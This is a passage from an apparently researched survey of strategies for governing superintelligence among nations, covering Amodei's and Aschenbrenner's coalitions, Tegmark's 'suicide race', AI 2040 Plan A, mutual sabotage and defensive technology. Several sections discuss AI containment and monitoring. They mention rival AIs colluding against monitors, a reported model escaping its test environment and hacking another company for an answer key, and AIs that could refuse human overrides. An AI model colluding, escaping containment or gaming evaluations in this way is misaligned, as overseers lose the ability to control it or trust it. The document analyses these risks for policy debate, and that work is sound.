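A few months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei went further and doubted that either governments or companies could safely be fully entrusted with AI. He cited as a warning the East India Company, a private firm that took on many of the powers of a state. He proposed checks on both, including auditing the most powerful models and letting the government block their release.

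That essay also gives the fullest account of the coalition. Members would share chips, deny them to adversaries, defend each other with AI, and coordinate on safety rules and on help for people who lose their jobs. They would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Amodei calls the members sovereign states with "full authority" over their own affairs, and hopes the whole world will eventually join. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the coalition as an alliance of like-minded democracies walling itself off from autocracies.

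The versions make quite different offers to outsiders.

| | What outsiders get | What they give up | If they refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Peaceful benefits, no interference, no attack with superintelligence | Their own superintelligence projects | The United States enforces the ban |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Benefits of AI | Competition with the democracies | Isolation, and a superior military against them |
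| Amodei, 2026 policy essay | Chips, shared defense, benefits of AI | AI-powered repression | No chips, containment |

Aschenbrenner would let the Chinese government keep its political system as long as it didn't build superintelligence. Under Amodei's 2026 terms, it would have to give up some of the most effective means of staying in power to join the coalition.

### OpenAI and the US government

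OpenAI's public position has been broadly the same, with more emphasis on business. Sam Altman, its chief executive, argued in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 for a US-led coalition to ensure that a democratic vision for AI prevails over an authoritarian one. In May 2025 the company began offering to help other countries build datacenters to spread what it called democratic AI. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy. Under Amodei's ranking, a large datacenter there would be a risk because the government could seize it. A later OpenAI paper on AI and international security focuses on how AI could improve scientific discovery, strategic planning and awareness of events, which it treats as core functions of statecraft.

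The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for global dominance. It calls for exporting a full package of American chips, models and software to countries willing to join an American AI alliance, and for stricter enforcement of export controls. The plan therefore combines incentives with restrictions, but countries qualify by using American technology, whatever their system of government. Amodei attacked the reasoning behind such exports when people used it to justify selling chips to China, comparing those sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

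The Action Plan aims for dominance in a market and in military technology. It doesn't describe an ending, because it includes no settlement with the losers.

### One power or an alliance?

Taken literally, an "eternal 1991" would not be a singleton, because the United States was not that powerful in the 1990s. To become one, the coalition would need AI that could defeat nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner expects its AI could do this, while Amodei says only that he isn't sure deterrence would hold against a country with powerful AI.

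If deterrence did fail, the coalition would have hard power over every outsider without having to govern them. Bostrom allows for a singleton that does little more than keep the peace, and Aschenbrenner's settlement is one. Other countries run their own affairs, but they can't build superintelligence, and the United States can stop any that try. They are not independent powers, because they may not build the decisive weapon. So if Aschenbrenner is right about what a lead can do, the result is a singleton, even if every member joined by choice.

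Amodei's coalition of sovereign states is harder to classify, because its classification depends on whether members can leave. Suppose Japan joins, receives chips and know-how for ten years, and then quits to build a superintelligence under its own command. If the other members allow this, the coalition was an alliance of separate powers. If they stop it, Japan's "full authority" over its affairs never covered the main source of military strength. The coalition can't both guarantee that no rival superintelligence appears and let members leave with everything they have learned.

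Members would have some influence while the coalition needed them. Leading chips depend on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory, so several countries could slow the project by refusing to supply it. But Aschenbrenner wants the giant datacenters to be in the United States. Once they were running, a threat to stop deliveries would matter less each year, especially if AI helped America make its own chips.

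The Quebec Agreement is a discouraging precedent. Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and in 1948 Britain gave up its right to consent to American use of the bomb. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. It could regain some independence because no one prevented it from building one, whereas a nonproliferation regime for superintelligence would aim to prevent other countries from building their own.

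A complete victory would thus most likely produce one power centered on Washington, with allies whose influence depends on American goodwill. Power within the coalition could stay divided only if using its AIs required the consent of several governments and each could enforce that requirement. Aschenbrenner hopes for such checks when he cites the Quebec Agreement, and Amodei wants more institutions involved in decisions about AI weapons. Neither explains how a smaller member could overrule the member that controls the AIs.

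### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, thinks the coalition would never get the chance to decide. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose if either finishes. He expects AI that matches humans at essentially every mental task to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. If the West scales quickly, China will do the same, and both will cut corners. Tegmark predicts an "eternal 1984" with a machine as Big Brother, rather than an eternal 1991.

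A simple calculation shows how much the risk of losing control matters. Suppose a government assigns a value of 1 to winning the race and keeping control of its AI, 0.6 to both sides holding back, 0.2 to living under a rival that has won and kept control, and 0 to nobody controlling the AI. A country that races alone loses control half the time. If both race, they are equally likely to come first, but the winner loses control 60% of the time because they hurry.

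| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We hold back | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| We race | 0.5 | 0.24 |

With these numbers, neither side gains by breaking a pause that the other keeps. But a government that expects its rival to race does better by racing too (0.24 rather than 0.1). If the risk for a country racing alone fell below 40%, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Tegmark's case is strongest if both sides believe the danger is great and each can see that the other believes it.

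Tegmark wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable AI built for specific purposes, such as discovering drugs. More general AI would have to wait until its developers could give a numerical safety guarantee, like those regulators demand for nuclear reactors. He argues that each country would adopt such rules out of self-interest, as it does for medicines. In the calculation above, holding back while the rival races is better only if joining the race would cut the chance of keeping control by more than two-thirds. So unless governments come to share Tegmark's pessimism, his strategy needs an agreement between them. One reader of his essay made this point and added that treaty-making had failed for nuclear weapons and climate change.

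Another reader thought the real disagreement was over which danger is greater. They guessed that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 5–25%, but the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50–75% if nobody acts to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs would value living under a rival at well below 0.2 and would accept a lot of risk to avoid it.

Aschenbrenner responds to worries about control by arguing that a long lead would give the coalition time for safety work. With a two-year lead, it could delay for six months during an intelligence explosion, while a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all". His argument depends on China staying two years behind while America builds as fast as it can. Tegmark thinks that the American effort would speed up China's. He also sees no credible plan for using the extra time, and he challenged companies that had one to publish it.

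His own alternative would not leave the world very multipolar. He expects that once the United States and China have similar rules, they will work together in "strong-arming the rest of the world" into adopting them too. If the two countries enforced one ban everywhere, they would be close to a singleton on that issue, though either could still return to the race.

### Would China wait for the offer?

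Aschenbrenner concedes that whoever is behind will have a strong reason to disable the leader's datacenters before the lead becomes permanent. Fearon's bargaining model can be used to estimate what it would take to prevent this. Suppose China has a 0.4 chance of winning a war today, and the chance will fall to 0.05 once the coalition has superintelligence. If victory is worth 1 to China and war would do it 0.1 in damage, its expected payoff is 0.3 from fighting now and −0.05 from fighting later.

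If Aschenbrenner's guarantee of noninterference is worth 0.5 to China and a broken promise is worth nothing, China should wait only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that America will keep its word. Amodei's terms are probably worth less to China's leaders, since the coalition would work against their system of government. If they valued those terms at 0.25, they would fight today even if they trusted America completely. Aschenbrenner's offer can succeed only if the promise is credible, while Amodei's requires a coalition so attractive that a government would weaken its own hold on power to join.

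Timing makes this harder, because Aschenbrenner would make the offer only once America was clearly winning, when China would have the most reason to attack and the least reason to believe a promise. His only solution is to win by a wide margin. Amodei's coalition can start recruiting immediately, which would give more time to build trust, though its first measure against China is to cut off chips. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will continue to deter, China's odds won't fall so sharply and it can wait, but the coalition won't have a decisive advantage either.

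*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticizes Amodei for leaving out the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and set off an arms race that neither wanted. The essay, published in Current Affairs, also calls his picture of good democracies against bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely by persuading people to treat AI as a matter of national defense. It bases this argument on Nathan Sears's work on the twentieth century, which found that governments failed to remove threats to all of humanity because they put the nation first.

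Amodei would answer that democracies had no safe alternative. One critic, Bauschard (2026), agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the step from a lead in AI to domination "more asserted than demonstrated", because factories, energy, minerals, engineers and alliances also matter. He also asks why America should expect to stay in control of an AI strong enough to make all those factors irrelevant.

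### The view from outside the coalition

China's government may not see itself as in the race that Aschenbrenner describes. In discussions summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts warned against treating the competition as a symmetric race. American companies tend to emphasize frontier breakthroughs, while China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. If that is China's real priority, the threat that justifies the coalition is smaller than its supporters think. The experts also worried that limited transparency and military use of AI could lead to miscalculation.

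Beijing has also presented itself as the more inclusive partner. In July 2025, days after the US AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could end up limited to a few countries and companies. This gives countries that Washington is courting someone else to bargain with, which makes the entente's incentives less persuasive.

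For a middle power such as India or Brazil, joining either version of the coalition means relying on someone else's superintelligence. Amodei wants to make joining more attractive and staying out less attractive, but a country that joins because it would otherwise get no chips has not chosen very freely. Aschenbrenner's outer circle gets benefits but no part in commanding the AI, and its members promise not to build their own. If the benefits stopped in 20 years, those countries could do little about it.

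### If someone seizes power in Washington

The coalition protects democracy only while its leading member stays democratic. Aschenbrenner argues that government control of AI is safer than company control, because a company's chief executive might be able to overthrow the government, and by then AI would have replaced most of the employees who could refuse to help. He points out that the US military could already seize power, but is held back by centuries-old laws, courts and norms, such as generals refusing illegal orders.

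Elsewhere, *Situational Awareness* explains why those restraints might fail. A dictator with a robotic army and police force, programmed to be "perfectly obedient", would no longer have to fear coups or rebellions. Aschenbrenner is writing about authoritarian rulers, but American robots would also obey illegal orders unless someone built them to refuse. The Project would give one government the means of a coup and remove one of the checks he relies on.

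Amodei takes this danger more seriously in his 2026 essays. He fears a drone army with too few "fingers on the button", and suggests giving a court or a legal review panel an off switch, or training the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, stop the government from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance, and give people access to AI as good as the government's when it takes them to court. These safeguards would have to be in place before anyone was strong enough to ignore them.

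A coalition with several independent centers of AI could offer another safeguard, since allies could resist a president who seized power in Washington. They would lose that ability if they handed over their chips and gave up their own projects. The nonproliferation rules that keep a hostile superintelligence from appearing abroad would therefore also leave no one able to resist a coup in the United States.

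### Where companies and governments stood in late 2026

In September 2026 Amodei gave up one of the entente's original steps, scaling quickly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, partly because progress had become drastically faster since about that summer. Amodei still feared leaving AI to authoritarian powers, so he wanted to keep the lead. Slowing down uses up part of that lead. If American companies worked at half speed for six months and Chinese companies didn't slow down, America would lose three months of its advantage.

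According to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk, then head of SpaceX, responded favorably. Karpf objected that the industry shouldn't police itself and that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) presented experts' assessments of new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. People who wanted America to go faster also criticized the proposal. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy 2026) sided with President Trump, who had posted repeatedly that week about winning.

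Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said the two leaders preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

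On November 19, Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen, and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had also agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

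Aschenbrenner doubted that the two countries could agree on binding limits before one of them had won, and these talks don't refute him. The countries had agreed to talk and had accepted some principles, but neither had given the other a way to verify compliance. Still, Washington was negotiating with Beijing while cutting off China's supply of chips, and it made an offer before it had won.

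## Several powers held in balance: AI 2040 Plan A, mutual sabotage and defensive technology

*AI 2040: Plan A* is largely about how Washington and Beijing might verify an agreement on AI, and what they could do once each could check on the other. Larsen, Dean and colleagues want the world to still be multipolar when it reaches superintelligence. Two other proposals share that goal but need less cooperation. In one, states sabotage each other's AI projects. In the other, defensive technology spreads so widely that no AI could win easily.

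### The 2029 agreement

The AI Futures Project says the companies in the scenario would build superintelligence in 2030 if left alone. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the president proposes a joint regulatory system to China. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices, but everyone else has to behave believably, which includes cheating when that benefits them. China accepts the proposal because it shares America's fears about AI and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

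Neither side trusts the other, so the deal has to be worth signing even if the other side cheats as much as it can. The two governments start with new chips. Only a few companies can design them and only a few factories can make them, so the governments tell those firms to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check that they do. Next they find the chips that already exist. Most are in datacenters that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and the governments can trace many of the rest through sales records. Alexander gives the team's estimate that the two countries could find 98.5%. They then move the chips to licensed datacenters, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing.

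The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimates that the hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new datacenter. Each country would regulate its own companies, without a world regulator, and everyone could verify what the others were doing.

Other countries later join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", in Alexander's words. They follow the rules and get datacenters on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. He says their membership isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI. India or Brazil would know more than under the entente, since they could see how the AIs were trained, but they would still depend on an arrangement between two larger powers.

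### How the leaders stay level

Companies in Plan A must publish everything about how they train their most advanced models, but customers' use of the models stays private. In Kokotajlo's 2019 model of a slow takeoff, the leader pulls ahead mainly because every project keeps half of its work secret. Publishing everything would let all the projects use the same innovations, so the leader would gain nothing on the others. The AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier because of this requirement.

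The United States and China also set a ceiling on how capable an AI may be, and they raise it together. They try to get most progress from computing power instead of better algorithms, because inspectors can count chips, but nobody can take back an algorithm once it has been published.

Economic growth could still upset the balance. Alexander gives the example of America's economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, America's economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than it was at the start, and America could crush China. The countries therefore confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and limit growth to about one doubling a year. As Buteau describes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, they sell permits for scarce computing power and robots. The proceeds fund a dividend to citizens, which most people need because only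 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

The plan also covers what would happen if the agreement collapsed. Suppose each country has 10 units of computing power when the deal starts and builds 90 more while it lasts. If the deal then failed, both would go back to racing with ten times as much computing power, and the intelligence explosion would be even faster than the one they had avoided. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this the "dry tinder" problem. Kokotajlo proposes letting each side destroy what the other has built since the deal began, which would return both to 10 units. Each could hold kill switches for the other's new datacenters, or the datacenters could be built in third countries, with America building in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that destroying them would kill nobody and would be less likely to start a world war.

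The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that vulnerable datacenters could give countries an incentive to strike first, unlike nuclear forces that can survive an attack. But a datacenter doesn't have to survive for the threat to work. If America destroyed China's 90 new units, China could still destroy America's, as long as its own switches worked. The danger is that a country could disable its rival's switches before striking, which would leave it with 100 units against 10. A country that feared losing its switches would also have a reason to use them immediately.

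Friedman's worry about false alarms is harder to answer. If there were a 2% chance each year that one side mistakenly destroyed the other's datacenters, the chance of it happening within ten years would be 18%. By then, those datacenters would be doing most of the work in the economy.

The host countries might also refuse. Kyle Corbitt, a critic quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese datacenters, particularly if Canada was chosen because America could easily hit the datacenters there. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the plan, provided the economics work out.

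### The pause at top-expert level

Progress under the proposal stays fast until the mid-2030s, although Axios' *First look* (2026) summed it up as slowing everything down. The countries then stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts and run millions or even billions of them, many of which work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks humans alone might not solve alignment in a decade, but a billion honest AIs that think 100 times as fast as people might do it in a few years.

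The countries pause at this level because they think they can still keep such AIs locked up. Connections out of the datacenters are so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out, and guards search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything it does. Having many developers therefore adds safety, because a misaligned AI would have to get past monitors trained by its maker's rivals. This works only if the monitors don't collude with it. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs come from rival countries but still make a deal against both.

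To argue that a race is dangerous, Kokotajlo cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. The incident is also evidence that containment is difficult, and Plan A would have to contain far more capable AIs for years.

Alexander thinks the pause can't last indefinitely because the agreement would eventually collapse. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons and its predecessor held for decades, but Russia and the United States let the arrangement lapse in 2026 after tensions over Ukraine. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips could also use them for a secret project, though the team expects it would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. And chips and algorithms would keep improving until a university laboratory could train a dangerous AI, and inspectors couldn't find every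 laboratory capable of that.

Friedman reports the project's estimate that the agreement has about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 6% a year, and the agreement would have only a 4% chance of lasting 50 years. Kokotajlo says the pause can continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved. The rules would allow that, but by this estimate the agreement would probably break down politically if the pause had to last for decades.

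### Who holds power after the handover

In 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they hand the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes control of nuclear weapons. The American president and China's leader still decide policy, but if either of them attempted a coup or tried to launch the missiles for no reason, the AI would refuse. Alexander argues that the remaining dangers, such as cheating on the deal and nuclear war, would come from badly behaved humans.

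An intelligence explosion starts soon afterwards. Alexander says it comes this soon only for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs asked for until 2100 to make sure it was safe, people should give them that time. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, would prefer a slower handover, and Mowshowitz says the plan's writers would too.

Whether this world still has several powers depends on how binding the agreements among its AIs are. Alexander expects each country to give its AIs its own values or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would then settle their conflicts through economic bargaining that humans couldn't follow. If the AIs controlling American and Chinese missiles could each later leave those bargains, the world would have at least two holders of hard power. If the bargains were permanently binding, the world would be a singleton, though one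 formed without conquest and with no central authority.

The second outcome seems more likely, because the handover is meant to ensure that nobody can break the agreement. If the AIs succeeded, no party could leave, and Bostrom distinguishes an ordinary treaty from a singleton by whether the parties can leave. The two governments would have consented to it, and they would know far more about what they were signing than the governments in *AI 2027* know about Consensus-1, because researchers all over the world would have studied the AIs for years.

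It is less clear whether they could change their minds. An AI that refuses to launch missiles during a coup must also refuse to give them back during one. It therefore has to judge which requests are legitimate, and a president who disagreed couldn't overrule it, so human control of the policy layer would depend on the AIs continuing to allow it.

### Dividing up space

The scenario's epilogue and its plan for space deal with dividing power on an even larger scale. In the version readers discuss on the AI Futures Project's announcement, people receive tickets to a share of the reachable universe, which they can keep or sell, and the rules forbid slavery and torture. One of the plan's writers replied that AIs would probably settle most of these questions in practice, and that the team wanted to give a concrete picture of possible answers.

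*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that people who were rich before advanced AI could buy other people's galaxies and keep them forever, which would leave a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by today's standards. The number of owners could fall from a billion to a few thousand without anyone using force.

Somebody would also have to protect these property rights across enormous distances. The space plan suggests that every probe sent to another star might carry a "nightwatchman" superintelligence to stop the colony from seizing others' resources. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this idea. If one galaxy attacked another, neighboring galaxies might not find out for millions of years, so the enforcer would have to be there already. Forethought proposes that no probe leave without a nightwatchman, and that each nightwatchman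 have a decisive strategic advantage within its colony. The colonists could otherwise govern themselves as they liked.

In Forethought's version, the nightwatchmen would together be a singleton, because no colony could resist them and they would all enforce the same code. People could still vote to change the code. Forethought recognizes that one bug could affect every nightwatchman at once, and would probably oppose the idea without very strong guarantees that they would enforce only a narrow set of rules. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, which would make the universe multipolar again.

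### Plans B, C, D and S

Larsen and colleagues compare Plan A with four other ways the United States might respond. The descriptions below follow Mowshowitz and Buteau. The last column is an inference from how each plan works.

| Plan | What the United States does | Powers left if it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Makes a verified deal with China to slow down | Several until 2040, then perhaps one by consent |
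| B | Sabotages rival projects to gain time | One |
| C | Uses up its lead on a shorter slowdown | One, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* |
| D | Races to superintelligence | One, if anybody keeps control |
| S | Joins a worldwide shutdown of AI development | As many as today |

Plan S is the only serious alternative to Plan A for keeping several powers. In a discussion with readers, the AI Futures Project conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The team prefers Plan A mainly because it expects a shutdown to be less stable and harder to win support for. Plan S also lets chip factories keep expanding slowly, and one reader pointed out that this would make the eventual intelligence explosion much faster if the shutdown failed. That reader proposed cutting chip production and banning research on better chips.

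Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that Plan A would work as written. He thinks people and AIs working together on alignment would probably convince themselves of wrong answers. But he calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, and hopes that evidence gathered along the way might persuade leaders to switch to Plan S.

### Would the two governments sign?

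Kokotajlo's team puts the probability of something like Plan A at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo gives it about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Together, the figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. He compares the plan to Russian roulette but considers every alternative worse. (Friedman reports a range of 3–15% for the individual writers, and Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* mentions that Kokotajlo has already revised his own estimate.)

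If the 48% estimate is also right, at least two-thirds of the cases in which the deal breaks down or is impaired must end without catastrophe. That is a lot to expect of countries returning to an arms race. That share is more believable if most breakdowns happen late, after years of alignment research, or if the kill switches work.

Friedman thinks the plan wrongly assumes that a shared fear is enough to produce a deal. China would sign to get American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. A deal that kept America well ahead would look to Beijing like containment. In Fearon's terms, inspections can solve the problem of cheating but can't create a division that both sides prefer to racing. Yishan expects China to accept equality but not a treaty that makes American superiority permanent. Mowshowitz admits that if this is right,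 even a wise American government might have no deal to offer. But he answers that a deal would create enormous benefits to share, and that many peace treaties looked impossible before they were signed.

Since publishing the plan, Kokotajlo has come to favor an easier first step, in which America regulates its own companies and then invites China to match the rules. He argues that slowing America would slow China too, because Chinese developers largely build on American progress. That would reduce what America loses by going first, but it wouldn't remove Friedman's objection, because Plan A still requires America to publish what keeps it ahead.

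Friedman also thinks the plan gives each government the other's strengths. Under it, an American president can suddenly direct private companies as easily as Beijing does, and China becomes as open to auditors as an American firm. Courts and Congress could block the president, and the Communist Party would have to expose some of its most sensitive work. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control parts of the chip supply and would want something in return. The team itself says much of the verification technology doesn't exist yet, although the scenario has worldwide inspections about three years after the first prototypes. Friedman would start with narrower obligations, such as notifications, crisis hotlines and limited access to civilian datacenters. Mowshowitz's best counterexample to this kind of skepticism is the pandemic, when governments closed much of the economy within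 weeks of considering such a step unthinkable.

Csaba Tóth argued in a comment on the launch post that politicians would take over the private AI companies if they came to believe that superintelligence was near and extremely dangerous. Two governments would then control the dozens of developers in Plan A. The states would still balance each other, but far fewer people would be in a position to check a president's use of the AIs.

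The rule on publishing research is controversial for a different reason. One critic in the discussion with the AI Futures Project expects researchers to eventually find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. If they had to publish it, inspecting giant datacenters would no longer help. This critic would restrict AI research to people with security clearance and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader replied that both governments would then know the algorithm and could each run it in secret. Publication protects the balance between states better because it leaves nobody with a private advantage, but it gives the same power to many more people. In the LessWrong comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone defended the team's assumptions by arguing that algorithmic leaps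 made with far less computing power than the frontier uses have been rare.

Ramez Naam calls Plan A a recipe for authoritarianism, however well intended, because of its controls on computing and research. He wants safety measures that preserve a decentralized and private society. Mowshowitz replies that Naam compares the plan with a future in which AI advances freely and nothing goes badly wrong, which AI 2040 doesn't consider a realistic option. The disagreement is mostly about whether superintelligence is coming, since people who doubt it see only the new powers the plan would give governments.

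### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI think rivals could check each other without first negotiating a broad agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Data Center Dynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* lists the methods, which range from spying and blackmailed insiders to cyberattacks and missile strikes on datacenters or their power supply.

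Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. MAIM works by denial, since the threat is to make the bid fail. Suppose that dominating the world is worth 1 to a state, an even balance is worth 0.4, and a bid that rivals wreck costs it 0.1. If rivals detect and stop the bid with probability s, the state can expect

(1 − s) × 1 − s × 0.1 = 1 − 1.1s

The state will prefer the balance if s, the share of bids its rivals stop, is above about 55%. If it also thinks it has an even chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and values that outcome at zero, a successful bid is worth only 0.5 on average and the threshold falls to 17%. MAIM is therefore strongest between governments that already fear losing control of a superintelligence they might build.

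*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* predicts that states will sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone approves. It recommends helping them do it well, by building up the means of sabotage and making clear in advance which actions would lead to which responses. If no country could build superintelligence alone, development would have to proceed on terms that all countries at least tacitly accepted. It would be slower, and no single country or company would become dominant.

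Detection is the main difficulty. A missile launch is easy to see, but an intelligence explosion might take place in a datacenter that was serving ordinary customers the day before. If the decisive period lasts a few weeks, spies have only that long to notice, convince their leaders and organize an attack. Sabotage also has to work every time. If it had an 80% chance of stopping each attempt at an intelligence explosion, a state that made three independent attempts would have about a 49% chance of succeeding at least once.

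States would also have to act on suspicion. Suppose a state would lose 0.4 if a rival's bid for dominance succeeded, and sabotage would carry an expected loss of 0.1 because it risks war. Assuming sabotage works, the state should attack whenever it thinks the chance of a bid is above 25%. At that threshold, three out of four attacks would hit projects that weren't bids. A state that waited for better evidence would make fewer mistaken attacks, but its rivals would know they could get further before it acted.

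Each mistaken attack could start a war. Building datacenters far from cities would reduce deaths, and agreed rules about escalation might help. But a government whose most valuable industry had just been attacked might not accept that the attack was limited. In the *AI 2027* variant with close rivals, a drone strike on one American company's datacenter abroad quickly leads to nuclear warnings.

Plan A uses inspections to reduce both problems. Each side knows where the other's datacenters are and what they are running, and has an agreed way to destroy them. Hendrycks regards compute destruction as a form of MAIM. In the comments on Plan A, he complained that the team hadn't credited the earlier paper even though he had pointed out the connection before publication. MAIM needs trust later than Plan A does. It could begin with spies and hackers alone, but the better it worked, the more its members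 would have to tell each other, until it resembled a treaty.

### Buterin's case for defense

Vitalik Buterin's objection to *AI 2027* suggests that making everyone else harder to defeat is another way to stop one power from winning. In *My response to AI 2027*, he argued that Kokotajlo and colleagues let the leading AI's destructive power grow enormously while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same. Yet AI cures most diseases in the same story, and a civilization that could do that could also clean the air in its buildings and test constantly for new infections. This would make it much harder to kill everyone with a dozen silent viruses. Buterin made similar arguments about hacking, where AI can help defenders remove flaws from software, and about persuasion, where people could use their own AIs to help them resist manipulation.

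Defenses of this kind don't have to be perfect, because their effects multiply. If each infected person would otherwise infect eight others, three measures that each halved the spread would reduce that number to one, and the outbreak would stop growing.

The same reasoning applies to a lead in AI. A leader whose ability doubles every d months needs a lead of d × log₂(k) months to become k times as capable as its rivals. Suppose good defenses mean an attacker must be ten times as capable to win. With a doubling time of three months, it would need a lead of about ten months, slightly more than the longest lead in *AI 2027*'s range. With a doubling time of one month, it would need only about 3.3 months. Defensive technology could therefore prevent an easy victory in a moderately fast takeoff but only delay one in a very fast takeoff.

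Defenders must also control their own defenses. By the time Consensus-1 attacks in *AI 2027*, it runs on most of the world's chips and builds much of the world's equipment, so it could presumably switch off the air filters too. Buterin's broader program, d/acc (short for "defensive acceleration"), partly addresses this. Besides pandemic protection, it includes open and secure hardware, mathematical proofs that software does what it should, and forms of physical security that don't concentrate power.

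A world that can defend itself has less need for a friendly superpower to protect it, and Buterin has remained wary of people who offer one. In his reaction to AI 2040, which Mowshowitz quotes, he says he is very uncomfortable with the idea that the good outcome is one where "our guys have controlling global dominance". He prefers Plan A's kill switches to controls that let a few governments or companies cut off whomever they dislike while exempting themselves. Plan A's switches set everyone back, which makes them harder to use for domination.

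But Buterin no longer relies on defense alone. He writes that if he were confident of superintelligence by 2030, he would be close to supporting Plan A, which he calls naive in a world where every other option is "naive squared". If AI turned out to be a normal technology, he would side with the plan's critics. He has no idea which world he is in, but thinks defensive technology is worth building in both. Mowshowitz agrees that it is worth building but thinks it would not be enough against superintelligence.

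Buterin therefore suggests that the two camps agree now on warning signs, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear by a certain date. Both camps could accept this, since skeptics expect the signs never to appear and worriers expect that they will. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and who would honor it, since AI developers have already rushed past several points where people once thought it obvious to stop.

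## Many competing minds: the em economy

Plan A relies on inspectors to keep any one power from winning, and mutual sabotage relies on spies. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a world in which ordinary economic competition has the same effect without anyone planning it. Its inhabitants are ems, working software copies of particular human brains. There are soon trillions of them, and none of their firms, cities or families rules the rest.

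Hanson, who argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 over whether one AI could outpace everyone else, assumes that cheap ems will be the next great change in technology and works out the consequences with textbook economics, physics and sociology. According to Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he puts the odds that the forecast is right in every detail at less than one in a thousand. But he expects the analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they do.

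### From a brain to a workforce

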